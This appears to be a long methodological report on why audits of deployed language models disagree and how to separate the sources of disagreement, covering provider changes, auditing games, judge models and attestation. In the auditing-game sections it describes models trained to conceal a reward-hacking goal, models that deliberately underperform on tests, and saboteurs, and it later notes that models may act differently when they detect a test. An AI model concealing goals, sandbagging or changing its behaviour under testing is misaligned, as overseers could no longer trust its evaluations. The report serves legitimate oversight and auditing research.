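Providers can have many partial rollouts running at once. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report that they removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that lets a company turn on a piece of software for only some users. If five flags were each on for a random half of users, two users would share a configuration only one time in 32. The many fingerprints that Ristea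 and Mavroudis recorded under single model names also suggest that mixed configurations are common.

Some differences depend on the customer's plan or the prompt rather than on chance. When Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code on April 7, the changelog entry described by VentureBeat listed API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers, but not individual subscribers. The prompt can also affect which model answers, because filters can pass a flagged Claude Fable 5 request to an Opus model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded this switch in a separate log entry. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could therefore have scored answers from two models as if they came from one.

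If a provider's staff use a different build from its customers, their failure to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence against the complaint. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers had.

### What providers leave out

Incident reports are most reliable about what changed and when, because only the provider has the deployment records and it has little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes. They are less reliable about motive. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but outsiders can't verify this. Nolan quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure, which explains why users suspected deliberate degradation but doesn't show that it happened.

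The reports don't show how often hidden changes happen, because all of these investigations followed public complaints. A change that nobody noticed, or that made answers better, would probably never have led to an investigation.

Some changes come to light only because a user finds them. One Claude Code user analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that the tool had cut the time it cached conversations from an hour to five minutes. VentureBeat reports that an Anthropic employee then confirmed to other users that the company had made a deliberate change on March 6. The change mainly affected costs and usage limits, and the April account doesn't mention it. In Reddit comments collected by InfoQ, users reported another omission, that Claude Code passes some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and shows this only in detailed logs.

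Tibo and the Codex team investigated complaints about Codex and found several small faults but no single large one, though even a thorough investigation can miss a cause. The faults included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Users' own setups had also become more complex, which can lower performance without any change by the provider.

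Another bug had been in Codex since October 1. It removed settings that some programs need to find fast math and GPU libraries, so those programs ran slowly or timed out. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes how an outside developer traced the bug. In one test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds with the bug and 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI fixed the bug in January 2026 after the developer reported it, more than two months after OpenAI had published its own findings.

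## Several auditors examining one model

The outside developer who found the Codex bug apparently tested something that OpenAI hadn't, and didn't dispute OpenAI's evidence. Whole audits can differ in the same way. Our two auditors have so far shared a list of 200 prompts, but in many safety audits each auditor also chooses the prompts, the tools and when to stop. These choices make up the auditor's search, which determines what outputs they collect. Their judgement is what they then conclude from those outputs. Two auditors who search differently can report different findings even if they would agree about every transcript that either collected.

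Evaluators in other fields also disagree. Kong and Cao (2026) note in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* that usability evaluators who apply the same method to the same interface can find markedly different problems.

### Four teams and a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. The model had learned to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective (seeking high scores in training instead of doing what its developers wanted). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

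All four teams investigated the same model, and the organizers knew the right answer, so the fourth team's failure wasn't a reasonable difference of opinion. But each team did the audit only once, so we can't tell how much skill, method, access and luck each contributed to the result. If we treat the teams as a random sample of similar teams, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

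People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

Auditors' access to the model can also decide the outcome. In another 2025 game that Sheshadri's team describes, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify them.

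An auditing game should also include models with nothing to find, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three saboteurs and two benign models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and picked at random would get this right one time in ten. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch.

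### Running the same auditor again

AI agents can replay a game as often as the researchers like. Anthropic gave its 2025 game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs.

If runs are independent, exactly one run will succeed in 23% of pairs, and both will succeed in less than 2%. So when one run finds the goal, a second run with the same auditor and model will usually miss it.

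Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At the single-run success rate, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. If Anthropic combined many more than four, the runs must have shared blind spots, or some correct answers must have been lost when the findings were combined. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

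Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. They gave an agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each set. At the end of a run, the agent makes ten guesses, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has a second model write batches of opening text for the audited model to continue.

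The best tool depended on the behavior:

| Hidden behavior | Chat only | Chat and one more tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that users might use to harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri summaries |
| Criticizes AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with batches of forced reply openings |

Petri is an open-source tool in which one model audits another. Agents that read summaries of 50 earlier Petri conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. An auditor who starts from a colleague's report may likewise search less widely.

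In the last row, the agent, the audited model and the judge are the same in both columns. Yet an auditor using only chat and one with the extra tool would reach opposite conclusions 88% of the time.

### What a failed search is worth

An auditor who doesn't find a behavior has learned something only if the search would probably have found it. Let $q$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has the behavior, and $d$ the chance that one run finds it if it is there. If runs are independent and never produce false findings, then after $k$ unsuccessful runs

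$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{q(1-d)^k}{q(1-d)^k + (1-q)}.$$

If the probability for the behavior of criticizing AI regulation starts at $q = 50\%$, one unsuccessful run with the extra tool lowers it to 6%, but one unsuccessful chat-only run lowers it to just 48%. Even five unsuccessful chat-only runs leave it at 42%.

When one auditor reports a behavior and another doesn't, their results don't carry equal weight. If the first has a transcript that clearly shows the behavior, the second's failure to find it is hardly evidence that the model lacks it, though it may be evidence that the behavior is rare or needs unusual prompts.

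The rare-failure calculation can't supply $d$, because it doesn't cover prompts the auditor never thought of. Auditing games provide estimates of $d$, but only for behaviors that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find than problems that arise on their own.

### Scans of code that doesn't change

When an agent audits a model, both behave randomly. Software source code is fixed, so any differences between repeated scans come from the auditor.

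*The History Is the Detector* (2026) had an AI agent scan one version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. A second scan added 32 new ones on average, so about a quarter of what one scan reported was missing from another. The ten scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Three scans covered 76% of the 243, and five covered 86%.

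Using the overlap between two scans to estimate how much both missed gives too low a figure when some findings are easier to make than others. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Two scans with about 134 findings each and 102 in common give an estimate of 176 findings in total, but the ten scans found 243. The method assumes that every finding is equally easy to make, whereas two scans mostly share the easy ones. The same bias would affect two audits of a model. Many of the 243 may also be false alarms, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that the agent found more real faults.

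Findings from different auditors overlap even less. *Mjolnir* (2026) had agents look for vulnerabilities in security firmware, running each of three models three times. The runs produced 44 distinct issues, only two of which were found by all three models. The models initially proposed similar numbers of candidate issues, but when reviewing them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools less to check them and discarded far more. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the models judged candidates, though they may also have proposed different ones.

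Auditors can report different faults even when they have identical instructions. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), two models audited the same five software tasks with the same prompts and checklist. Both found that three of the tasks relied on data that nobody had loaded, but only one found three further faults, including a wrong file path.

### Two AI auditors and one panel of judges

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating how an auditor's search affects a language model's score. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each used Petri to audit the same two targets 20 times per behavior. Each auditor invented its own scenarios, and the same three judge models scored all the transcripts from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of the unwanted behavior.

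| Behavior and target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Because the judges were the same, these gaps must come from what the auditors elicited or from judges reacting differently to the two auditors' scenarios. Grok elicited much more reward hacking from both targets but slightly less sycophancy from its own model, so it wasn't simply the tougher auditor. However, the intervals for the sycophancy comparison overlap.

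Comparing single audits would not have revealed even the largest gap between auditors. The published interval for Grok auditing Grok on reward hacking implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between audits. The difference between two such audits would have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, more than the 3.1-point gap between the two auditors' averages.

The auditor's briefing mattered as much as the choice of auditor. When Slater and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts from a related benchmark, the average reward-hacking score it gave Grok rose from 1.70 to 6.12. Giving auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase in reward-hacking scores. Giving Grok a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score it gave its own model from 4.78 to 1.32. The codebase may have made the scenarios more realistic or less imaginative, and the experiment doesn't distinguish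 between these explanations.

Some differences between auditors came from blocked requests and tool errors, not from the target. Filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's requests in most of the tests of harmful compliance, so the researchers had to drop it from that comparison. In one sycophancy audit, Grok wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no conversation took place. The judges gave this empty audit the lowest score, which is also the score a model would get for behaving perfectly.

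### Joint tests by government institutes

In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same benchmarks on the open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the three institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, differed by more than 5 points. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

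On a reading test, the scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The teams had deliberately written different prompts, so there was no error to correct. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the Singapore team included four worked examples. Because the prompts differed in several ways at once, the scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

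*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which covered AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and institutes from several countries graded the transcripts in nine languages. This removes differences in how the institutes search. But the teams mostly graded different languages, and this nested design makes it hard to separate the graders' standards from the effects of language and translation. For example, the two judge models were usually more lenient than the human graders but were stricter in Mandarin. The judges may handle Mandarin differently, or the Mandarin graders may have been more lenient than their colleagues. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's English gradings, and such overlap can reveal a difference in standards between teams.

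In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia agreed on a common baseline, then each varied different settings. Two open models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the second model did so on 39. Two institutes that ran each task only once could therefore list different tasks as solved, even with the same setup.

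More attempts don't help when the test setup is faulty. Both models failed one task all ten times, and the transcripts showed that an agent couldn't download a file it needed. The testers could open the same file in an ordinary browser, so the test environment probably caused the failures.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, and the other three OpenAI models were more likely to cooperate with misuse.

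The exchange gave each company's models a second set of tests from a rival with different methods. It is less useful for measuring disagreement between auditors, because Anthropic's verdict on o3 and OpenAI's verdict on Claude Opus 4 differ in both the auditor and the model. Comparing models within one company's results is safer, since any strictness the company applies equally to all models cancels out.

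To separate the effects of the auditors from those of the models, both companies would need to run their full tests on the same models and grade some of the same transcripts. Even then, a company might know its own models' weaknesses and search for them more effectively than its rival.

### Two auditors and a known answer

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, the same records of other agents rerunning published machine-learning experiments. The auditors checked whether the agents had really measured the numbers they reported. Among 7,332 results that matched the expected values, Codex rejected 369 and Claude rejected 173.

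From those totals alone, Codex might be too strict or Claude too lenient. Two human reviewers settled the matter for 818 results from eight papers:

| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid results caught, out of 39 | 31 | 24 |
| Valid results wrongly rejected, out of 779 | 4 | 4 |

Claude rejected fewer results than Codex because it missed more violations, and Codex's extra rejections brought no extra false alarms in this sample. Several results can depend on the same piece of evidence, so Codex's seven additional catches may not be independent. Together the auditors caught at least 31 of the 39 invalid results and possibly all of them, depending on how many they both missed.

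In the full data, Claude rejected none of the 961 matching results that Claude Opus 5 had produced from the original code, while Codex rejected 43. A general preference for Claude models doesn't explain this apparent favoritism, because Claude rejected 41 results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex rejected 63, about the same ratio as for Gemini 3.8 Flash (119 to 173).

Giving both auditors the same files didn't fully separate judgement from search, because each auditor still decided which files to open. Claude might have missed a violation either because it never opened the relevant script or because it read the script and saw nothing wrong.

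### Swapping transcripts

Exchanging transcripts, the test suggested earlier for comparing graders, can also separate most of two auditors' search from their judgement. Let $F_{ij}$ be the number of failures that auditor $j$ counts in the transcripts collected by auditor $i$. Suppose each auditor has collected 50 conversations, with these results:

| | Auditor A grades | Auditor B grades |
|---|---|---|
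| A's transcripts | 12 | 10 |
| B's transcripts | 4 | 3 |

Without the swap, readers would see only A's 12 failures and B's 3. The gap of 9 splits into two parts:

$$\text{search} = \tfrac12\big[(F_{AA}-F_{BA}) + (F_{AB}-F_{BB})\big] = \tfrac12(8+7) = 7.5,$$

$$\text{judgement} = \tfrac12\big[(F_{AA}-F_{AB}) + (F_{BA}-F_{BB})\big] = \tfrac12(2+1) = 1.5.$$

In this example, the auditors largely agree about what counts as a failure, but auditor A elicited more failures. Training them to grade alike would therefore barely narrow the gap between their results.

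Swapping transcripts can also explain why only A reports a finding. If B reads A's transcripts and agrees, B's search missed the behavior. If B reads them and sees nothing wrong, the two auditors judge the same evidence differently. If A finds the behavior in B's transcripts, B collected the evidence but didn't recognize it. Neither auditor should see the other's conclusions before judging the transcripts. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a similar precaution. After feedback on its second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, the network moved the judge models' verdicts to a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human graders.

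The search part still includes the audited model's randomness and any change in the served configuration between the audits. Auditors also use judgement during the search when deciding which odd replies to follow up. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. In a swap, that kind of error counts as judgement if it happens at the end of the audit, but as search if it happens early and misdirects the auditor.

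No published study seems to have made this swap between two complete audits of one language model. The 2024 pilot came close, but the institutes read each other's logs to find bugs, not to measure how far their judgements differed. Slater and colleagues did half of it by scoring one set of audits under two rubrics. Under the rubric with a 1–10 scale, providing codebases clearly reduced reward hacking in three of four pairs of auditor and target. When the same transcripts were scored with another team's yes/no rubric, there was only weak evidence of a reduction.

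*DeepFact* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, comes closest to a full swap. Its AI agents first checked claims independently, then each compared its own answers and evidence with another agent's and decided between them. The revised decisions were more accurate than those of the agent under review. It made little difference whether a stronger agent reviewed a weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the agents were limited more by the evidence they had found than by their ability to judge it. Judgement may matter more in a safety audit, because it is harder to settle whether a model's reply is harmful than whether a factual claim is true.

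## How to run an audit that separates the sources

An auditor can build small versions of most of these experiments into a single audit, but has to plan for them before sending the first request. The procedure below suits audits of a closed model that use a fixed prompt list and judge models as graders.

### Log every request and keep every output

For each request, the auditor should log the full text, the system prompt, every setting (including those left at their defaults), the time, the account, the region and the endpoint. The auditor should also log everything the provider returns besides the reply. A stop reason shows whether a filter blocked the request, a model name can show that another model answered, and two replies with the same identifier may be copies from a cache.

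*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends a similar record. Evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, settings, prompt templates and exact version of the evaluation code. They should label each run as a debugging, development or final run.

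An auditor can't check some details of a hosted model, such as its arithmetic. Zhang and Chu recommend recording these as unverified. Readers can then see what the auditor didn't control.

The auditor should store every output, including blocked replies, error messages and the results of abandoned runs. Before grading starts, they should write down how to count blocked requests and whether a badly formatted answer can pass.

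### Run a pilot and set the sample size

A pilot needs several outputs per prompt, repeated gradings of each output, and at least two judges. For example, an auditor could draw four outputs for each of 40 prompts and have two judges grade every output twice, for a total of 160 outputs and 640 gradings. The pilot should include every category of prompt, because the variance between repeated gradings can differ by category. In Messing's safety data, it ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes.

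Suppose that in the pilot one judge gives conflicting verdicts to two fresh outputs of the same prompt 12% of the time, and to the same output graded twice 3% of the time. Halving these rates gives a variance of 0.015 from the judge's inconsistency alone and 0.06 for fresh outputs, which includes that inconsistency.

The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change between two dates at the 5% significance level. For that, the change must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), so the standard error can be at most 1.07 points. With the same prompts on both dates, each date needs

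$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.06}{0.0107^2} \approx 1{,}050 \text{ outputs},$$

or about five for each of 200 prompts. Without the pilot, an auditor who assumed a 15% failure rate and used the formula $p(1-p)$ would have planned for about 2,200.

The pilot also shows whether double grading is worthwhile. Grading every output twice would lower the variance from 0.06 to 0.0525, so the audit would need an eighth fewer outputs for the same precision. This saves money only if producing an output costs more than six times as much as grading it once.

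Messing suggests recalibrating or dropping a judge with a large offset. If the judges instead disagree about particular outputs, someone should read those outputs. Messing also recommends starting the pilot with a wide range of judges, then dropping each in turn to see whether the result depends on it.

A small pilot seems to be enough for these choices. Messing found that a pilot gave the same broad guidance as a full run eight times its size. In simulations under the study's default assumptions, the estimates always identified the most useful improvement.

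An auditor who rewords the prompts or grading instructions after seeing the pilot should use different prompts for the final audit. The International Network calls failing to keep the pilot and final prompts separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of tuning.

### Collect the outputs alongside a control

The auditor should send the whole prompt list once a day for five days, at different hours and in a new random order each day, instead of drawing all five outputs for a prompt at once. The auditor can then compare the outputs from the first and last days. If the list is too long to send every day, the auditor should at least repeat the first day's prompts on the last day.

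With 200 outputs on each day, the difference in failure rates has a standard error of 2.4 points, so this check reliably detects only changes of about 7 points or more. A statistical test on the text of the replies is more sensitive. The days in between matter too, because comparing only the first and last days would miss a fault that starts on the second day and ends on the fourth. Spreading the requests over several accounts reduces the risk that a partial rollout affects every request.

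The auditor should run the control, an open-weight model, locally on the same prompts and keep it exactly the same throughout the audit. Before each run, Zhang and Chu checked every weight file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does. For runs that changed only the arithmetic, they also used a "canary", a small calculation whose result shows which number format the chip is using.

If the auditor fixes the seeds and uses batch-invariant serving, the control should return exactly the same text every time. Any difference then means the auditor's prompts, software or machine has changed, and the auditor can see it without a statistical test. Without this setup, the auditor has to compare failure rates, and should choose a control that fails on some prompts and passes on others.

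A control doesn't use the provider's interface, so it won't show when the provider changes the default for a setting that the auditor left blank.

The auditor should also keep some prompts private. Ristea and Mavroudis propose testing model identity with a public set of prompts that anyone can rerun and a private set that changes over time. If behavior stays the same on the public prompts but shifts on the private ones, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

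### Grade blind, with anchors mixed in

After collection, the auditor should shuffle all the outputs and remove dates, account names and model names before grading. Without shuffling, a judge update or human grader fatigue partway through grading could look like a change in the model. If a model names itself in a reply, the auditor can replace the name with a neutral word. The auditor can also rotate judges across the outputs so that consistent differences in their strictness cancel out, but all the judges should grade some outputs in common.

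The auditor should regularly regrade an anchor set of about 200 stored outputs, mixed in with the new ones, for instance at the start and end of each audit. At the pilot's 3% conflict rate, about six verdicts should change each time, with no tendency toward pass or fail. If 16 change and 14 of those go from pass to fail, the judge has probably become stricter, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 240.

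Half of the anchors could be a random sample of outputs and the other half borderline cases. Verdicts on the borderline cases change first when a judge changes, but they exaggerate the effect on the failure rate, so the auditor should estimate that effect from the random half only. With 100 random anchors, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. To correct an audit for a shift smaller than that, the auditor should regrade all the stored outputs.

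### From pattern to diagnosis

| What the auditor finds | Most likely source | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The two audits differ no more than repeated outputs do | Output variance | Whether there is also a change too small to detect |
| Anchor verdicts change about equally in both directions | Grader inconsistency | Whether a new, equally strict judge has replaced the old one |
| Anchor verdicts change mostly in one direction | A change in the grader | Whether the served model changed too |
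| The anchors and the control are stable, but the audited model's score shifts | A change in the served model | Which part changed, and whether the grader misreads a new style of answer |
| The anchors are stable, but the audited model and the control both shift | The auditor's prompts or software | Whether the served model changed too |
| After swapping transcripts, the graders agree, but the two sets have different failure rates | Different outputs or searches | Whether chance, the search or a changed model made them different |
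| After swapping transcripts, one grader is stricter on both sets | Grader offset | Which grader is right |
| Two accounts get different results on the same day | Different configurations for different users | How many users get each one |
| Public prompts are stable, but private ones shift | Adaptation to the public prompts | Whether it was deliberate |

Auditors cannot distinguish some causes from verdicts alone, however much data they collect. Suppose a provider sends each request at random, with equal probability, to one of two configurations, which fail a certain prompt 10% and 30% of the time. The verdicts will have the same distribution as those of a single configuration that fails 20% of the time. Only the text of the replies or the provider's metadata could reveal that there are two configurations.

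The judge may also misread a new style of answer, and its scores on the anchors would stay stable because the anchors contain only the old phrasing. A person should check a sample of the new outputs whenever the served model seems to have changed.

The International Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. If a newer version fails less often, it may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognizing the audit's prompts. None of the patterns in the table distinguishes these explanations.

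### Resolving a 6-point dispute

The two auditors who found 24 and 36 failures collected only one output per prompt. Suppose they had followed this procedure, with five outputs for each of the same 200 prompts. Auditor A tests the model in March and reports 120 failures out of 1,000, or 12%. Auditor B tests the same snapshot in June and reports 180, or 18%. In July they try to find out why their rates differ.

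The auditors first check the logs. Both audits used the same settings and counted blocked requests as passes. The provider's filters blocked six requests in March and eight in June, so blocking could account for at most 0.2 points of the difference between the two results.

Next, each judge regrades its own auditor's 200 anchors. A's judge changes seven verdicts, four in one direction and three in the other. B's judge changes five, split three and two. Neither shows any sign of a new standard, so the original verdicts are still usable. Each judge then grades the other auditor's outputs:

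| | Failures according to A's judge | Failures according to B's judge |
|---|---|---|
| March outputs (A) | 120 | 148 |
| June outputs (B) | 151 | 180 |

A's judge finds 31 more failures in the June outputs than in the March outputs, and B's judge finds 32 more, an average of 31.5. B's judge finds 28 more failures than A's in the March outputs and 29 more in the June outputs, an average of 28.5. About 3.2 points of the 6-point gap therefore come from the outputs and about 2.9 from the grading.

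The part of the difference that comes from the outputs could still be due to chance. With the pilot's variance of 0.06 and 1,000 outputs on each date, the standard error of that part is 1.1 points. The observed 3.2 points is 2.9 times the standard error, and an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 250.

Both auditors also ran the same control on the same type of GPU. The control's replies in March and June match word for word, so the prompts and the shared software hadn't changed. To check whether their accounts get different configurations, the auditors send the whole list five times from each account on one day in July. Using A's judge, they count 149 failures from one account and 153 from the other. Both counts are close to June's 151 and well above March's 120, which points to a change over time rather than a difference between users.

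The auditors still have to check whether a new style of answer is causing A's judge to make more mistakes. A person who can't see the dates reads every output the judge flagged and rejects 11 of the 120 flags from March and 14 of the 151 from June, about 9% in each case. The same person reads 100 outputs that the judge passed from each date and finds one missed failure in March and two in June. The judge doesn't seem to be misreading the newer outputs more often than the older ones.

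The judges disagreed about what the rule covers. B's judge alone flagged 75 outputs, and A's judge alone flagged 18. In 58 of the 75, the model described an attack in general terms and then declined to give details. The rule against helping with a cyberattack didn't address that case, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a violation.

The auditors can now publish a joint result. The failure rate rose from 12.0% to 15.1% under A's reading of the rule, and from 14.8% to 18.0% under B's. The 95% interval for the rise is about 1.0 to 5.3 points. The auditors can't tell whether the provider changed the weights, a filter or something else, so they ask the provider what changed between March and June.

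### What the procedure costs

| Step | Requests to the audited model | Gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 160 | 640 |
| Main audit, graded by both judges | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One regrading of the anchors by both judges | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,160 | 3,040 |
| One output and one grading per prompt | 200 | 200 |

At an assumed price of 2 cents per output and 1 cent per grading, the full procedure costs about $54, compared with $6 for the simple audit. If people did all the grading, at three minutes per grading, it would take 152 hours, so most auditors will want judge models to do most of the grading and people to grade a sample. If each output came from an agent run, which might cost $5, the outputs alone would cost $5,800, and the auditor would have to settle for detecting only larger changes.

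The control is cheap to run. On a rented H100, Zhang and Chu's 4-billion-parameter model cost $42.49 per million decisions in strict 32-bit arithmetic and $5.63 in BF16. Each decision took one step of the model. A written reply costs more because it takes one step per token, but a control needs only about a thousand replies.

The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators should prioritize when money is short. A sensible rule is to start with whatever the auditor can't do later, even with a larger budget. That includes logging requests and storing outputs, which costs almost nothing. Regrading can wait as long as the files exist.

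An auditor limited to 200 requests could draw two outputs for each of 100 prompts. If 12 of the 100 pairs conflict, the estimated conflict rate is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to judge whether a 6-point gap could be chance. A second judge could then grade 50 of the outputs. Fifty outputs are too few to measure an offset well, but if the judges disagree on five, reading those five may reveal an unclear word in the rule.

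An auditor who can test on only one date can still measure output variance, grader inconsistency, grader disagreement and differences between accounts, but cannot measure version drift unless the provider still offers an older snapshot to test on the same day. The report should state the date and limit its claim to that date. The auditor can give the next auditor a baseline by storing the outputs, a set of anchors and the control's replies.

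### What providers could supply

Providers could make much of this work unnecessary. They could offer snapshots that fix the whole served configuration, not only the weights, so that an auditor could repeat an audit on the same system months later. They could also keep the old snapshot available for a while after an update, so that an auditor could compare the old and new versions on the same day with the same grader.

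A dated notice of every change would help auditors even if it gave few details. In the dispute above, a notice of a filter update in May would have given the auditors a specific cause to test. However, a provider will only report changes that it notices and that it counts as changes. Some past complaints were caused by bugs that the provider discovered only weeks later.

Hardware attestation would give auditors evidence that doesn't depend on such announcements. In the version that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, it works roughly like this:

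1. The provider loads the weights and serving software into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.
2. The hardware issues a signed report that identifies exactly what the provider loaded and ties it to a signing key held inside the protected environment.
3. The environment signs each reply with that key.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the report and stores both with the reply.

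Three months later, the auditor can compare a new report with the old one without seeing the weights. If any part of the attested configuration has changed, the reports will differ. This would be especially useful when an auditor tests a model before release, because users could then check that the public model is the one the auditor tested.

Attestation still requires the auditor to trust the hardware's maker, and to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly and run it honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a provider who controls the whole attestation system could defeat it. The attestation report also covers only what runs inside the protected environment, so a filter on another server could change without affecting the report.

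Requiring reports to match exactly may be too strict in practice. If each fingerprint that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded for `gpt-4.1` were a separate attested configuration, a certificate for one configuration would cover at most 7.2% of their requests. An auditor would then have to certify a list of configurations and decide which differences are harmless.

Ristea and Mavroudis name cost as the main limitation but give no figures. Providers would need suitable hardware, substantial engineering work and a key management system, which doesn't yet exist for AI. A related approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove mathematically that it used a particular model without revealing the model. Researchers are still developing these methods.

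### What official documents require

NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on running benchmarks, is voluntary and apparently still a draft. NIST released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's guidance still cited that draft in July. NIST's list of AI updates showed no final version in early December, although it also omits the January draft.

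Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices in the draft that would help separate the sources. Evaluators should document their settings, track results over time, and consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times in their own work. They quote the draft as naming two sources of variation that add together: the model's random sampling and the choice of test items. An evaluator who counted only those two would leave out the judge's offset, which dominated the variation in Messing's safety data.

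The International Network's guidance does more to address judges. It recommends checking a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, and suggests considering several judges and measuring their agreement. It also suggests comparing a model's scores with those its developer published, which could reveal a faulty host but might miss a later change to the model if the developer updates the published scores too. The guidance excludes red-team tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most safety audits therefore fall outside its scope, but its advice on records applies equally well to them.

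Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to document the architecture and the training process. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to be reproducible.

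Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the Act relies on the assumption that an audit stays informative until someone declares a change. That assumption fails when a provider doesn't declare a change to a model, or decides that the change isn't substantial.

California's SB 53 uses similar wording. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses (ZwillGen). Large developers must also publish a framework that covers, among other things, their use of outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

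A new default effort setting, an updated filter or a switch to 8-bit weights might not count as a substantial modification under either law. Any of them could still change a failure rate by several percentage points, so auditors can't treat the lack of an official notice as evidence that the served model hasn't changed.
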